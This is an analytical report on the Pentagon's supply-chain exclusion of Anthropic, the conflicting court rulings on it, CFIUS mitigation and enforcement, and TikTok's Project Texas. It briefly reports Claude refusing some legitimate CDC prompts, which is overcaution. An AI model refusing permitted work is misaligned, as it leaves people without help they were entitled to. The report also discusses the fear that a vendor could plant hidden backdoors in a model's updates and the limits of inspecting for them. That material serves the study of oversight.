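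Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered all its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

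According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael gave three main reasons: Anthropic had refused the contract term, it could alter the model's guardrails and weights, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use.

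Anthropic sued on March 9 in both courts because only the D.C. Circuit may hear a challenge under section 4713. Judge Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the two social-media directives on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war. For the next few months Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies, but defence contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts.

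### Two courts on the same events

| Issue | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Does Anthropic's conduct fit the definition of a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law targets covert sabotage | Yes, because building in limits can "manipulate" a product |
| Less intrusive measures | No evidence that officials considered any | The Secretary could choose a clean break |
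| Notice | The company was entitled to it beforehand | Afterwards was enough, and any error was harmless |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The government responded to a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden attacks, not open disagreement about contract terms. By the time she ruled, the government had narrowed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael had declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and the government's lawyers then based their case on the possibility that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from other vendors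 in asking questions and explaining its refusal in public.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, read "manipulate" to include shaping a product so that it will not perform some function the customer wants. On that reading, they did not need to find a hidden plan. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

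The evidence about refusals is weaker than it first looks. In a 2025 episode that the government cited repeatedly, the ordinary commercial Claude declined some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military's version, Claude Gov, has fewer safeguards. According to Lin, the two disputed prohibitions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. Still, the majority's point does not depend on those prohibitions, because Anthropic decides how each new Claude will behave and the Pentagon has to accept the result or go without.

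Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that the verbs around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", limit its meaning to subversive and deceptive acts. She thought the Act was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or face the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

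The rulings conflict on the Constitution but not formally on the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, whose definition is narrower.

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, but they disagreed about why the government acted. Lin pointed out that the usage restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. In his memo, Michael counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. The government had also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, so signing the new terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

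The government answered that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered nothing until Anthropic refused the term. The D.C. Circuit agreed, finding that the department acted because of the company's refusal, not its support for regulating AI.

Each account fits part of the record. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic unless it accepted the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. But Anthropic's refusal does not explain why he tried to forbid private firms from having any dealings with the company, which the government's lawyers later admitted he had no legal power to do. Lin was reviewing that order and the President's, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal exclusion, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

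Notice was also in dispute. Anthropic said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic (2026)) that it did not receive the signed section 4713 determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. Lin thought earlier notice could have changed the outcome, because the company could have explained that it has no remote access to a deployed Claude. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from earlier that August about Hesai, a Chinese company the Pentagon had blacklisted. There the court refused to presume that a chance to respond would have made no difference.

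In Anthropic's own case, the department sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit majority therefore held that Anthropic could no longer show that late notice had hurt it. The majority also accepted that the need to move quickly justified letting the company respond after the exclusion. Hegseth had already announced in February, "This decision is final," so the later chance to respond may have meant little.

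### Was a narrower remedy available?

Michael's memo did not discuss milder measures, and according to Lin neither did anything else in the record she reviewed. Hegseth repeated the statute's wording that no milder measures were reasonably available, and sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the discussion that section 3252 requires. The evidence strongly favours Anthropic on whether officials weighed the alternatives before March 3.

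The D.C. Circuit said the Secretary did not have to go through lesser measures one by one. Once he had identified the risk, he could make "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each prime contractor used Claude. On that reading, the burden of working out a narrower remedy can be enough to rule it out. This leaves the requirement to try lesser measures first with little force in an emergency, but a department at war cannot negotiate indefinitely with a supplier it no longer trusts.

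The department had four obvious alternatives. Whether they would have worked is a separate question, and both sides have a reasonable case on each.

**Ending the contract.** The simplest course was to stop buying from Anthropic. Nobody disputed that the department could choose another vendor, and the company had offered to help with the change. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed that the department did not wind down the relationship through ordinary channels. The government's best reply is that Claude also reached the military inside other companies' products, which ending a direct contract would not affect. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules can cover subcontractors too, citing one that restricts subcontracts above $45,000 with barred firms. But that rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products and applies only to firms the government has already moved to bar or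 suspend. The department could perhaps have banned Claude in its own contracts with the main suppliers, which would have had a similar effect without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

One lesser measure was to limit where the military used Claude. Michael feared that Claude would fail in combat, which is not an obvious reason to remove it from routine office work. The government's later conduct also suggests that it could distinguish between uses. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was beginning to use Mythos. The objection to such a limit is practical, because someone would have had to sort every contractor's uses of Claude into safe and unsafe, and office software can feed into military planning. But the removal order also required officials to find Claude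 in every system, even if they did not have to judge each use.

**Contract language.** The two sides exchanged drafts from December until March 4, and Michael's email that day suggests a deal was near. Anthropic could have promised, for example, never to withdraw or alter a model during an operation. It did offer to allow exceptions to its two prohibitions, but Michael recalled that the department would have had to call the company "in real time" to get one. The department saw this as a private firm claiming a place in the chain of command. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the government's case without accusing the company of planning sabotage, arguing that commanders cannot be certain what they will be able to do when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. New wording could have removed that uncertainty only if one side had given way on the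 two prohibited uses, and it would not have satisfied an official who thought Anthropic might break its word.

The department could have kept a version of Claude it had already tested and refused later ones until it was satisfied, because Claude does not change once it is installed on the department's systems. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it. The government gave Lin no evidence that its tests would miss a deliberate flaw.

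The D.C. Circuit replied that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A frozen model soon falls behind those of rivals and enemies, and each replacement would come from the same distrusted company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If she is right, a model could pass the tests and still contain something hidden.

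The two courts considered different stages of the model's life. The law firm Jones Walker noted that in April the D.C. Circuit had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Anthropic cannot affect them after delivery, which undermines the fear of a shutdown in mid-battle. It can affect them before delivery because it trains them, as can every other AI developer.

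A fixed version of Claude would have worked for a while, though not forever, and the government relied on one itself. Its removal order let the military keep using Claude for up to 180 days while treating the company as an urgent threat. Anthropic objected to this contradiction in its request to suspend the exclusion, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government can fairly say that removing a working system during a war would also have been dangerous. But if a tested copy of Claude was safe enough to use for six months, the department probably had time to hear from Anthropic and compare the alternatives before it decided.

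### What each ruling binds

The California ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Lin also held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction barring the agencies she found had taken part from carrying out the President's directive. The ruling does not oblige anyone to buy Claude, and an agency may still end a contract for lawful reasons. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Because Lin sits on a trial court, her decision binds the parties but not other judges.

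The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps the section 4713 exclusion in force, so the Pentagon can refuse Claude in its own contracts and in work contractors do for it. The exclusion does not cover civilian agencies or a defence contractor's other business. As a precedent, the ruling applies much more widely, because Congress sends every challenge under section 4713 to that court. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it, the broad meaning of "manipulate" will apply whenever the head of any agency uses this power against any supplier, American or foreign.

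CCIA, a technology trade association that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what now counts as a supply-chain risk. The worry is understandable because most software has limits that its maker chose. The majority's reasoning would not make every such limit grounds for exclusion, because an agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security. But judges will defer heavily to that finding.

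On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

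The full court had not decided by November 20 whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and reported no settlement.

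## How a mitigation agreement is written and enforced

The D.C. Circuit did not require the Pentagon to try milder measures before excluding Anthropic. By contrast, when a foreign investor buys into an American company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) normally looks first for conditions that would make the deal safe, and blocks it only if it cannot find any. The Treasury chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy, State and Homeland Security. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions, according to its annual report to Congress.

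CFIUS can act only when there is a transaction. It cannot review DeepSeek's website, because DeepSeek can offer the site without buying an American company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also outside its reach, because it concerned a purchase contract, not an investment. But CFIUS's mitigation agreements are the most developed American example of remediation.

### From notice to signature

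Most filings are voluntary, but companies must file for some investments, mainly in businesses that develop critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. They can submit a full notice or a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. Many companies file voluntarily to get a "safe harbor", which means that neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen a cleared deal unless officials discover a false statement or a serious breach of an agreement. CFIUS also looks for unreported deals. In 2025 it found thousands of possible ones, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings on nine.

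A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If officials need longer, they open an investigation of up to 45 more days, which they can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. Officials investigated more than half of the 207 notices in 2025.

CFIUS must analyse the risk before it can demand conditions. It defines a threat as the foreign investor's intent and capability to harm national security, a vulnerability as a weak point in the American business, and a consequence as the damage that could result if the investor exploited that weak point. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Risk-based analysis*, also requires "credible evidence demonstrating the risk".

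Suppose a fund with ties to a hostile government wants a controlling stake in an American company that runs an AI model for hospitals. The threat depends on the fund's ties and record. The vulnerability is that the company holds patients' prompts and can change the model at any time. The consequence might be blackmail of patients who work for the U.S. government, or a failure in the hospitals. A mitigation agreement mostly reduces the vulnerability, for example by keeping the fund's staff away from the data, because it can do little about the hostile government's intentions.

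The Treasury then picks one or more agencies to lead the talks. They must base the terms on the risk analysis and consider whether the terms will be effective, verifiable and possible to monitor over the long term. CFIUS has published a matrix with example terms, but it warns that it may propose quite different ones, or offer none and recommend that the President prohibit the deal.

Many negotiations last longer than the statutory deadline allows. When time runs out, companies can ask to withdraw the notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. Companies withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. Most of the withdrawals came after CFIUS had told the companies of a security risk and they wanted more time to consider its terms. The law firm Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* suggests that Chinese buyers go through more of these rounds than others.

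Most notices end without conditions. CFIUS cleared 15 of the 2025 notices under mitigation agreements, which officials from seven agencies signed for the government. In seven other cases the companies abandoned the deal, either because CFIUS could not find terms that would resolve the risk or because the companies refused the terms it proposed. If the companies will not abandon a deal, CFIUS can refer it to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

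A presidential ban is not always final. The report for 2025 mentions a mitigation agreement that followed a new review of a deal the President had prohibited earlier that year. It does not name the companies, but the description fits Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, which President Biden blocked in January 2025 and President Trump allowed in June.

The law requires CFIUS to keep what companies tell it confidential, including the fact that they filed. The public therefore rarely sees an agreement, and a company's customers may not know it has one.

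### What the terms require

CFIUS lists the usual terms in its annual report. In the table below, each appears beside the main risk it addresses.

| Term | What the company must do | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | Keep certain facilities and operations in the United States, and give officials the chance to object before it moves stored data | A foreign government obtains data under its own law |
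| Access limits | Separate its networks and admit only authorised people to sensitive systems | The investor's staff copy data or technology |
| Limits on sharing | Withhold certain designs, trade secrets or technical information from the investor | Know-how goes to a rival military or industry |
| Approved directors | Appoint a director or board observer whom the government accepts, often with a security committee | The owner steers the company against American interests |
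| Security officer | Employ an approved person who oversees daily compliance | Staff ignore the agreement or do not understand it |
| Audits and monitors | Hire outsiders to check its conduct | The company conceals a violation |
| Government veto | Obtain approval for certain suppliers, or before the investor increases its stake | A later change undoes the protection |
| Assured supply | Keep making a product, and warn officials before it stops | The owner cuts off something the government needs |

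Companies can also sell a sensitive unit or leave it out of the deal. This helps when a business is next to a military base, because record-keeping can't remove a risk that comes from the location.

The terms vary greatly in how much work they create. *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, looked closely at 19 agreements. The four that dealt with assured supply all contained the same two duties, to keep making the product and to tell officials about changes. Checking compliance with such an agreement may involve little more than confirming that a factory still makes a certain part. The five agreements about data or information security generally had more measures, including technical restrictions that officials need specialists to assess.

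Almost half of the agreements the Defense Department monitored at the end of 2022 addressed some kind of supply risk. Its officials therefore had examples to draw on for a promise by Anthropic not to withdraw Claude during an operation.

### Remedies matched to foreign control

The Pentagon has its own remedies for defence contractors with foreign owners, and they become stricter as the owner's power over the company increases. Before a company can get the facility clearance it needs for classified work, it must address what officials call foreign ownership, control or influence.

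If a foreign investor holds shares but has no right to appoint a director, a board resolution is usually enough. In it, the board acknowledges the investor and commits to keeping it away from classified information. If the investor can appoint a director but does not control the company, the company needs a security control agreement, which adds government-approved outside directors and a board committee for security matters.

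An investor that does control the company may be represented on its board under a special security agreement, but the limits are tighter. The company generally cannot access the most sensitive categories of classified information unless officials find that this serves the national interest. A proxy agreement removes that restriction because the owner gives its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances. The owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale of the company. A voting trust is similar, but also transfers legal title to the shares.

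CFIUS uses some of the same devices, and they can fail. In 2024 it resolved a case in which a company's majority shareholders had removed all the independent directors. This left the security director's seat vacant, and the board's security committee stopped functioning, so nobody was doing the oversight the agreement required. According to CFIUS, the company paid $8.5 million.

These remedies were built for American businesses that can run on their own once the owner steps back. They suit an AI vendor less well if its foreign parent trains the model. A board of Americans with security clearances could refuse to hand over customers' data, but it could not tell through board oversight alone whether the next version of the model contained a backdoor.

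### Who checks that a company complies

The Treasury assigns at least one agency to monitor each agreement, and since 2019 it has also assigned itself to every new one. The first months are the busiest. The company nominates a security officer, writes policies on matters such as cybersecurity and visitors, and hires any outside auditor. Officials must approve much of this, and some agreements set a deadline after which they can no longer object.

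Of the 19 agreements in GAO's sample, 17 required the company to appoint people who met set criteria. One company had 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be an American resident without a second nationality and eligible for a Secret clearance. Sixteen agreements gave officials the right to enter and inspect, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor. An auditor checks compliance over a past period, while a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the government.

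The company pays these outsiders, which saves public money but gives them a reason to please the business they are supposed to watch. Officials can reject a nominee and shape the audit plan, and recent agreements require companies to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest. Treasury officials told GAO they hoped to rely less on outside monitors once they had more staff.

On a site visit, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and test who can get into which rooms and systems. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. Site visits depend less on what the company chooses to report than any other part of the process does, and they take the most time.

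GAO found that the committee had far more agreements than it could monitor as closely as it wanted. The number rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, roughly quadrupling in the last ten of those years. Defense Department officials wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. Treasury officials thought they should normally visit a company at least once a year, but for many agreements they visited about once every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements within its expertise because it lacked staff.

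The auditors also found no written, committee-wide procedure for deciding on penalties. All the members must agree to a fine, and officials said that reaching consensus strained their resources and delayed action. The committee had no shared procedure for ending mitigation agreements either. Most agreements have no end date, although the law requires officials to review them periodically and end those that no longer address a threat.

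According to GAO's updates, the Treasury had carried out three of the five recommendations by mid-2025, and committee members had agreed to consider every two years whether to terminate each agreement. As of April 2025, the penalty procedure was still a draft.

### A breach and its price: T-Mobile

The best-documented breach involves T-Mobile US, a mobile operator majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom. In 2018 T-Mobile signed an agreement with CFIUS as part of its merger with its rival Sprint. The agreement required T-Mobile to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data, and to report any such access promptly.

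CFIUS found that T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to data between August 2020 and June 2021. The company also did not report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any harm. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, but it has not described the harm.

T-Mobile gave a milder account, blaming technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's and affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. It said the data never left the law enforcement community and that it had reported the matter "in a timely manner", according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). The two accounts directly conflict on the reporting, and outsiders cannot settle this because the evidence is confidential.

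CFIUS has not published how it first learned of the access, but it complained that T-Mobile reported some incidents late, which suggests that the company's own reports were at least one source. Most violations come to light because companies report them, according to Colin Costello, a lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies on CFIUS from 2016 to 2020. Self-reporting works only if staff notice a problem and believe the company will be better off admitting it than hiding it.

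CFIUS sent T-Mobile a notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case in 2024 for $60 million, the largest fine in its history. It announced the fine that August, about four years after the first unauthorised access. It also named the company, a break with past practice according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). CFIUS could do so because T-Mobile had already disclosed the agreement. T-Mobile kept its merger and its licence to operate, and promised to work with CFIUS on compliance.

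The fine was well below the legal limit, which was then $250,000 per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the merger was worth tens of billions of dollars. A later rule raised the $250,000 figure to $5 million, according to *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active Despite Decrease*, by the law firm Fenwick. The change makes no difference for large deals, but it matters to small companies, whose deals may be worth less than $5 million.

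CFIUS can do more than fine companies. In another 2024 case, companies had failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when their deal closed. They agreed to pay $18 million, and the foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary. CFIUS could waive part of the fine if they completed the sale and other corrective steps. It can also reopen its review of a deal. For small, first-time mistakes that did no harm, it usually sends a letter recording the violation, which can count against the company if it commits another.

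### Fewer visits and no disclosed fines

In 2025, the first year of the second Trump administration, site visits fell by about half and CFIUS disclosed no fines, while most other figures changed little. The transaction totals come from Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, and the other numbers come from CFIUS's reports for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions reviewed, by declaration or notice | 325 | 347 |
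| Notices with any mitigation measure or condition | 25 | 25 |
| Agreements and conditions monitored at year's end | 242 | 234 |
| Agreements and conditions terminated | 25 | 23 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Penalties disclosed | 5 | None |

The 25 notices with mitigation in 2025 include cleared deals, deals that had temporary measures while CFIUS was still reviewing them, and abandoned deals that had measures to limit the risk while the companies unwound them.

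A government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 explains part of the fall in visits, and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes serious disruption to the committee's work. But at the 2024 pace, officials would have made only about nine visits in those six weeks, and the drop was 39. The backlog and staff shortages that CFIUS reported probably prevented more visits, though it has not said how many.

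The comparison with 2024 also exaggerates the change, because 2024 was unusual. Officials made 43 visits in 2023. The Treasury had been hiring compliance staff, and a senior official had told companies to expect more visits. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, calculated a five-year average of 47 visits, which falls to 39 without 2024. It concluded that inspections had returned to their historical range and that the decline was not a wholesale retreat from enforcement.

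The historical range is not very reassuring, however, because it includes the years when GAO found that officials could not visit as often as they thought necessary. Forty visits among 234 agreements is about one for every six, compared with about one for every three in 2024. Some companies need no visit, such as one that only has to keep making a part, but others need several a year. CFIUS does not publish which kind of company it skipped, so readers cannot tell from the totals whether officials missed routine visits or important ones.

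The absence of reported fines is even harder to interpret. Fenwick wrote that CFIUS imposed no penalties even where it found violations, but Pillsbury cautioned that a lack of disclosed fines does not mean there were none. The committee's own records support Pillsbury's caution, since its report for 2024 counts five penalties, four for breaches of agreements and one for false statements, while its website describes only four in all. Fines also come years after the conduct, as T-Mobile's did, so a year without any may reflect past cases more than current enforcement effort.

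CFIUS was already requiring mitigation less often before the change of government. The *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* by the law firm Dechert puts the share of notices cleared with mitigation at about 14% in 2022, 15% in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Dechert notes that the trend fits the new administration's policy but that the figures do not show that the policy caused it.

### Agreements that end on a date

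That policy is the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a presidential memorandum issued on February 21. It says the administration will stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which it lists as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It says agreements should generally consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time". The staff time saved would go towards investments from partner countries.

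There is a good case for ending old agreements, because many outlast their purpose. Costello called the oldest ones "Zombie" agreements because the risk has faded or another rule now covers it. Companies still pay for the auditors, and officials who already have too many cases still read the reports. Ending such an agreement frees officials to visit a company that presents a real danger. Treasury officials also told GAO that violations typically happen early, while a company is still setting up its procedures, which suggests that a few years of close supervision may catch most of them.

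A company can end some risks with a single action, such as selling a unit, moving its servers, deleting a set of records or replacing a piece of software. One agreement GAO examined required the company to replace certain software while an outside monitor made on-site checks and reported to the government, and there was nothing left to monitor once the last copy was gone.

Even these one-off duties need supervision until the company has finished them. In 2023 CFIUS fined one company $200,000 and another $100,000 for missing deadlines for foreign buyers to sell their interests. Both had repeatedly broken other terms and had been slow to warn CFIUS that they would be late. The fines were far smaller than the cost of selling in a bad market, which may be why the deadlines were missed.

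A deadline works badly for software that its owner keeps changing. An inspector can clear the current version, but next month's update may contain something new. The risk is greater with a hosted AI model, because the vendor can replace it without the customer noticing. The data risk also continues, since users send new prompts every day and the company hires new staff who can read them. A company can build access controls by a fixed date, but somebody has to keep checking that they still work.

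For software from an adversary country, a strict version of the policy would therefore leave little room for remediation. The owner could sell the American business, which would end the risk from its ownership, or CFIUS could recommend a prohibition. The memorandum rejects continuing obligations, such as a review of every update, that might have let the owner stay. ByteDance spent years negotiating such terms for TikTok without winning approval. The administration may well think a sale or a ban is the right result, reasoning that an overstretched committee cannot supervise a hostile owner for ever. Costello expects the administration to favour permanent solutions, such as the sale of high-risk units.

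CFIUS did not apply the policy strictly in its first year. The terms it agreed or imposed in 2025 still included continuing duties such as annual reports, independent audits and approval for visits by foreign nationals. Some of those agreements probably covered investors from friendly countries, to whom the memorandum's ban on open-ended agreements does not directly apply.

An agreement could also have an end date without assuming that the risk will be gone by then. GAO described a Department of Homeland Security agreement with a sunset clause. When officials reviewed it, they renewed only the measures for risks that still concerned them. For software, an agreement could require the company to submit every significant update for inspection for as long as it sold the product. That would spare the company the cost of indefinite general supervision, but it would not suit products that change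 many times a day, as Kaspersky's did.

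## TikTok's Project Texas and why the US government refused it

In August 2022 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, offered to let an American company inspect every change to TikTok's software before it reached American users. The offer was part of a draft mitigation agreement with the US government, and TikTok called its plan for carrying out the terms Project Texas. In March 2023, after more than two years of talks, officials told ByteDance that the draft did not remove the danger and that ByteDance would have to sell TikTok's US business.

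CFIUS was involved because ByteDance had bought another video app, Musical.ly, in November 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok the next year. In August 2020 the committee found ByteDance's early proposals inadequate, and President Trump ordered the company to sell the assets behind TikTok's US operation. ByteDance went to court, and both sides then asked the judges to pause the case while they looked for an alternative, according to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024).

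### The design, part by part

The plan responded to officials' concerns that Beijing might obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched, and that TikTok's software might contain deliberate or accidental security holes. Perault and Sacks (2023) described the plan in *Project Texas* after TikTok executives briefed them. Perault's research centre had received money from TikTok, but the court record confirms the plan's main features.

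A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), would employ everyone who had access to Americans' private data, worked on the app's code or moderated content for American users. The subsidiary was meant to stop ByteDance's managers, or Chinese officials behind them, from giving orders to those employees. ByteDance would still own it, but the US government would approve its three directors, who could have no ties to ByteDance and would report to CFIUS. Staff would have to be US citizens or permanent residents, and officials could reject any candidate. The arrangement borrowed from the Pentagon's rules for defence contractors with foreign owners.

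To keep personal data from Beijing, Oracle, an American cloud computing company, would store it and run "gateways" that all incoming and outgoing traffic would pass through. The draft sorted the data into three tiers. Protected data, such as passwords and private messages, would stay with USDS except under "limited access protocols" in cases such as emergencies and legal investigations. Excepted data included scrambled usernames and phone numbers, which TikTok needs to route traffic. Public data was anything users had posted for everyone to see. ByteDance could receive excepted and public data, because TikTok cannot show Americans' videos abroad unless some data leaves the country.

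ByteDance's engineers, including those in China, would keep writing TikTok's software. Oracle would inspect the source code for hidden functions and security holes in secure "transparency centres", and an independent inspector approved by CFIUS would check it too. Because a company could show inspectors one version and ship another, Oracle would also compile the app, turning the source code into the program that phones run, and deliver it to the app stores, according to CyberScoop's *Inside TikTok’s proposal to address US national security concerns*. This went further than Kaspersky's code-review centres.

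The plan treated the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, as a separate risk because Beijing might secretly use it to promote or bury a subject. USDS would train and run the American version inside Oracle's cloud. USDS and Oracle would check its behaviour against TikTok's published policies and audit "heating", the practice of employees boosting a video by hand. A TikTok official told CyberScoop that Oracle would make sure a model that removed videos showing too much skin was not also removing criticism of China.

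Finally, ByteDance might break the agreement undetected. Five outside firms, paid by TikTok, would monitor compliance alongside CFIUS and Oracle: the source-code inspector, an auditor to confirm that TikTok had deleted old data from its own servers, a cybersecurity auditor, a compliance monitor and a compliance auditor. Officials could impose fines or order a temporary shutdown of the app.

### What TikTok built without a signature

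TikTok estimated that USDS would cost $1.5 billion to set up and between $700 million and $1 billion a year to run. It started work before it had an agreement and had spent more than $2 billion by May 2024. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) sets out the company's account of its progress, which Perault had not verified.

By then USDS had more than 2,000 employees, up from about 700 in January 2023. Every American user was on a version of TikTok that ran in Oracle's cloud. Oracle was reviewing code at centres in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia, and it could shut down the app for Americans by cutting off all data flows.

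Other parts were unfinished or missing. TikTok had not finished deleting Americans' old data from foreign servers, and Oracle's extra layer of monitoring software around the app was not ready. USDS had no independent board because the government had not approved TikTok's nominees. It had no compliance monitor because there was no agreement to monitor, and Oracle had no official to report risks to. TikTok could build the technical controls alone, but it needed the government's cooperation to make USDS answer to anyone other than ByteDance.

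### The government's objections and TikTok's replies

The government gave its fullest public explanation in July 2024, sixteen months after the refusal, in a sworn statement by David Newman, a senior national security official at the Justice Department. He made the statement for the court case over the law Congress had passed against TikTok. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) contains a redacted version, along with replies from TikTok's expert witnesses.

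The size of the software was one obstacle. ByteDance had told officials that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed, and ByteDance changes it regularly. Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department representative on CFIUS who gave evidence for TikTok, called the comparison misleading because the total included the software on TikTok's servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. He said that reviewers scan code automatically, compare its open-source parts with the public originals and read selected parts by hand. After the first review, for which the draft agreement allowed Oracle 180 days, they need to examine only the changes.

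Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor who also gave evidence for TikTok, objected that Newman was demanding "perfect review", which no software company could provide. That is a fair criticism, but Newman was worried about flaws that a capable state had deliberately hidden, which scans and samples are less likely to catch than ordinary mistakes.

Newman also argued that even a perfect code review would miss some abuse. An employee could heat videos that suited Beijing with the tool TikTok uses for commercial promotion, and users would see nothing unusual. Simkins replied that USDS would have to approve each heating campaign, and that Oracle and the monitor would compare the records with TikTok's policies. Those checks would probably expose crude interference, but they would be less effective against many small choices that each had a plausible commercial reason.

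Officials objected most strongly to the data that would still go to China and to the continuing role of ByteDance's executives in TikTok's US operations. Newman wrote that an auditor could see data leaving Oracle's cloud but could not tell whether ByteDance wanted it to fix a fault or to meet a request from Chinese intelligence. Chinese law forbids companies to reveal such requests. Simkins answered that the exceptions that let data leave were narrow and that American officials would have to approve every access protocol. He and Newman gave conflicting accounts of whether users could choose to have their data treated as excepted. TikTok's witnesses acknowledged that ByteDance would receive some data, so the dispute was about how much it would receive and how dangerous that was.

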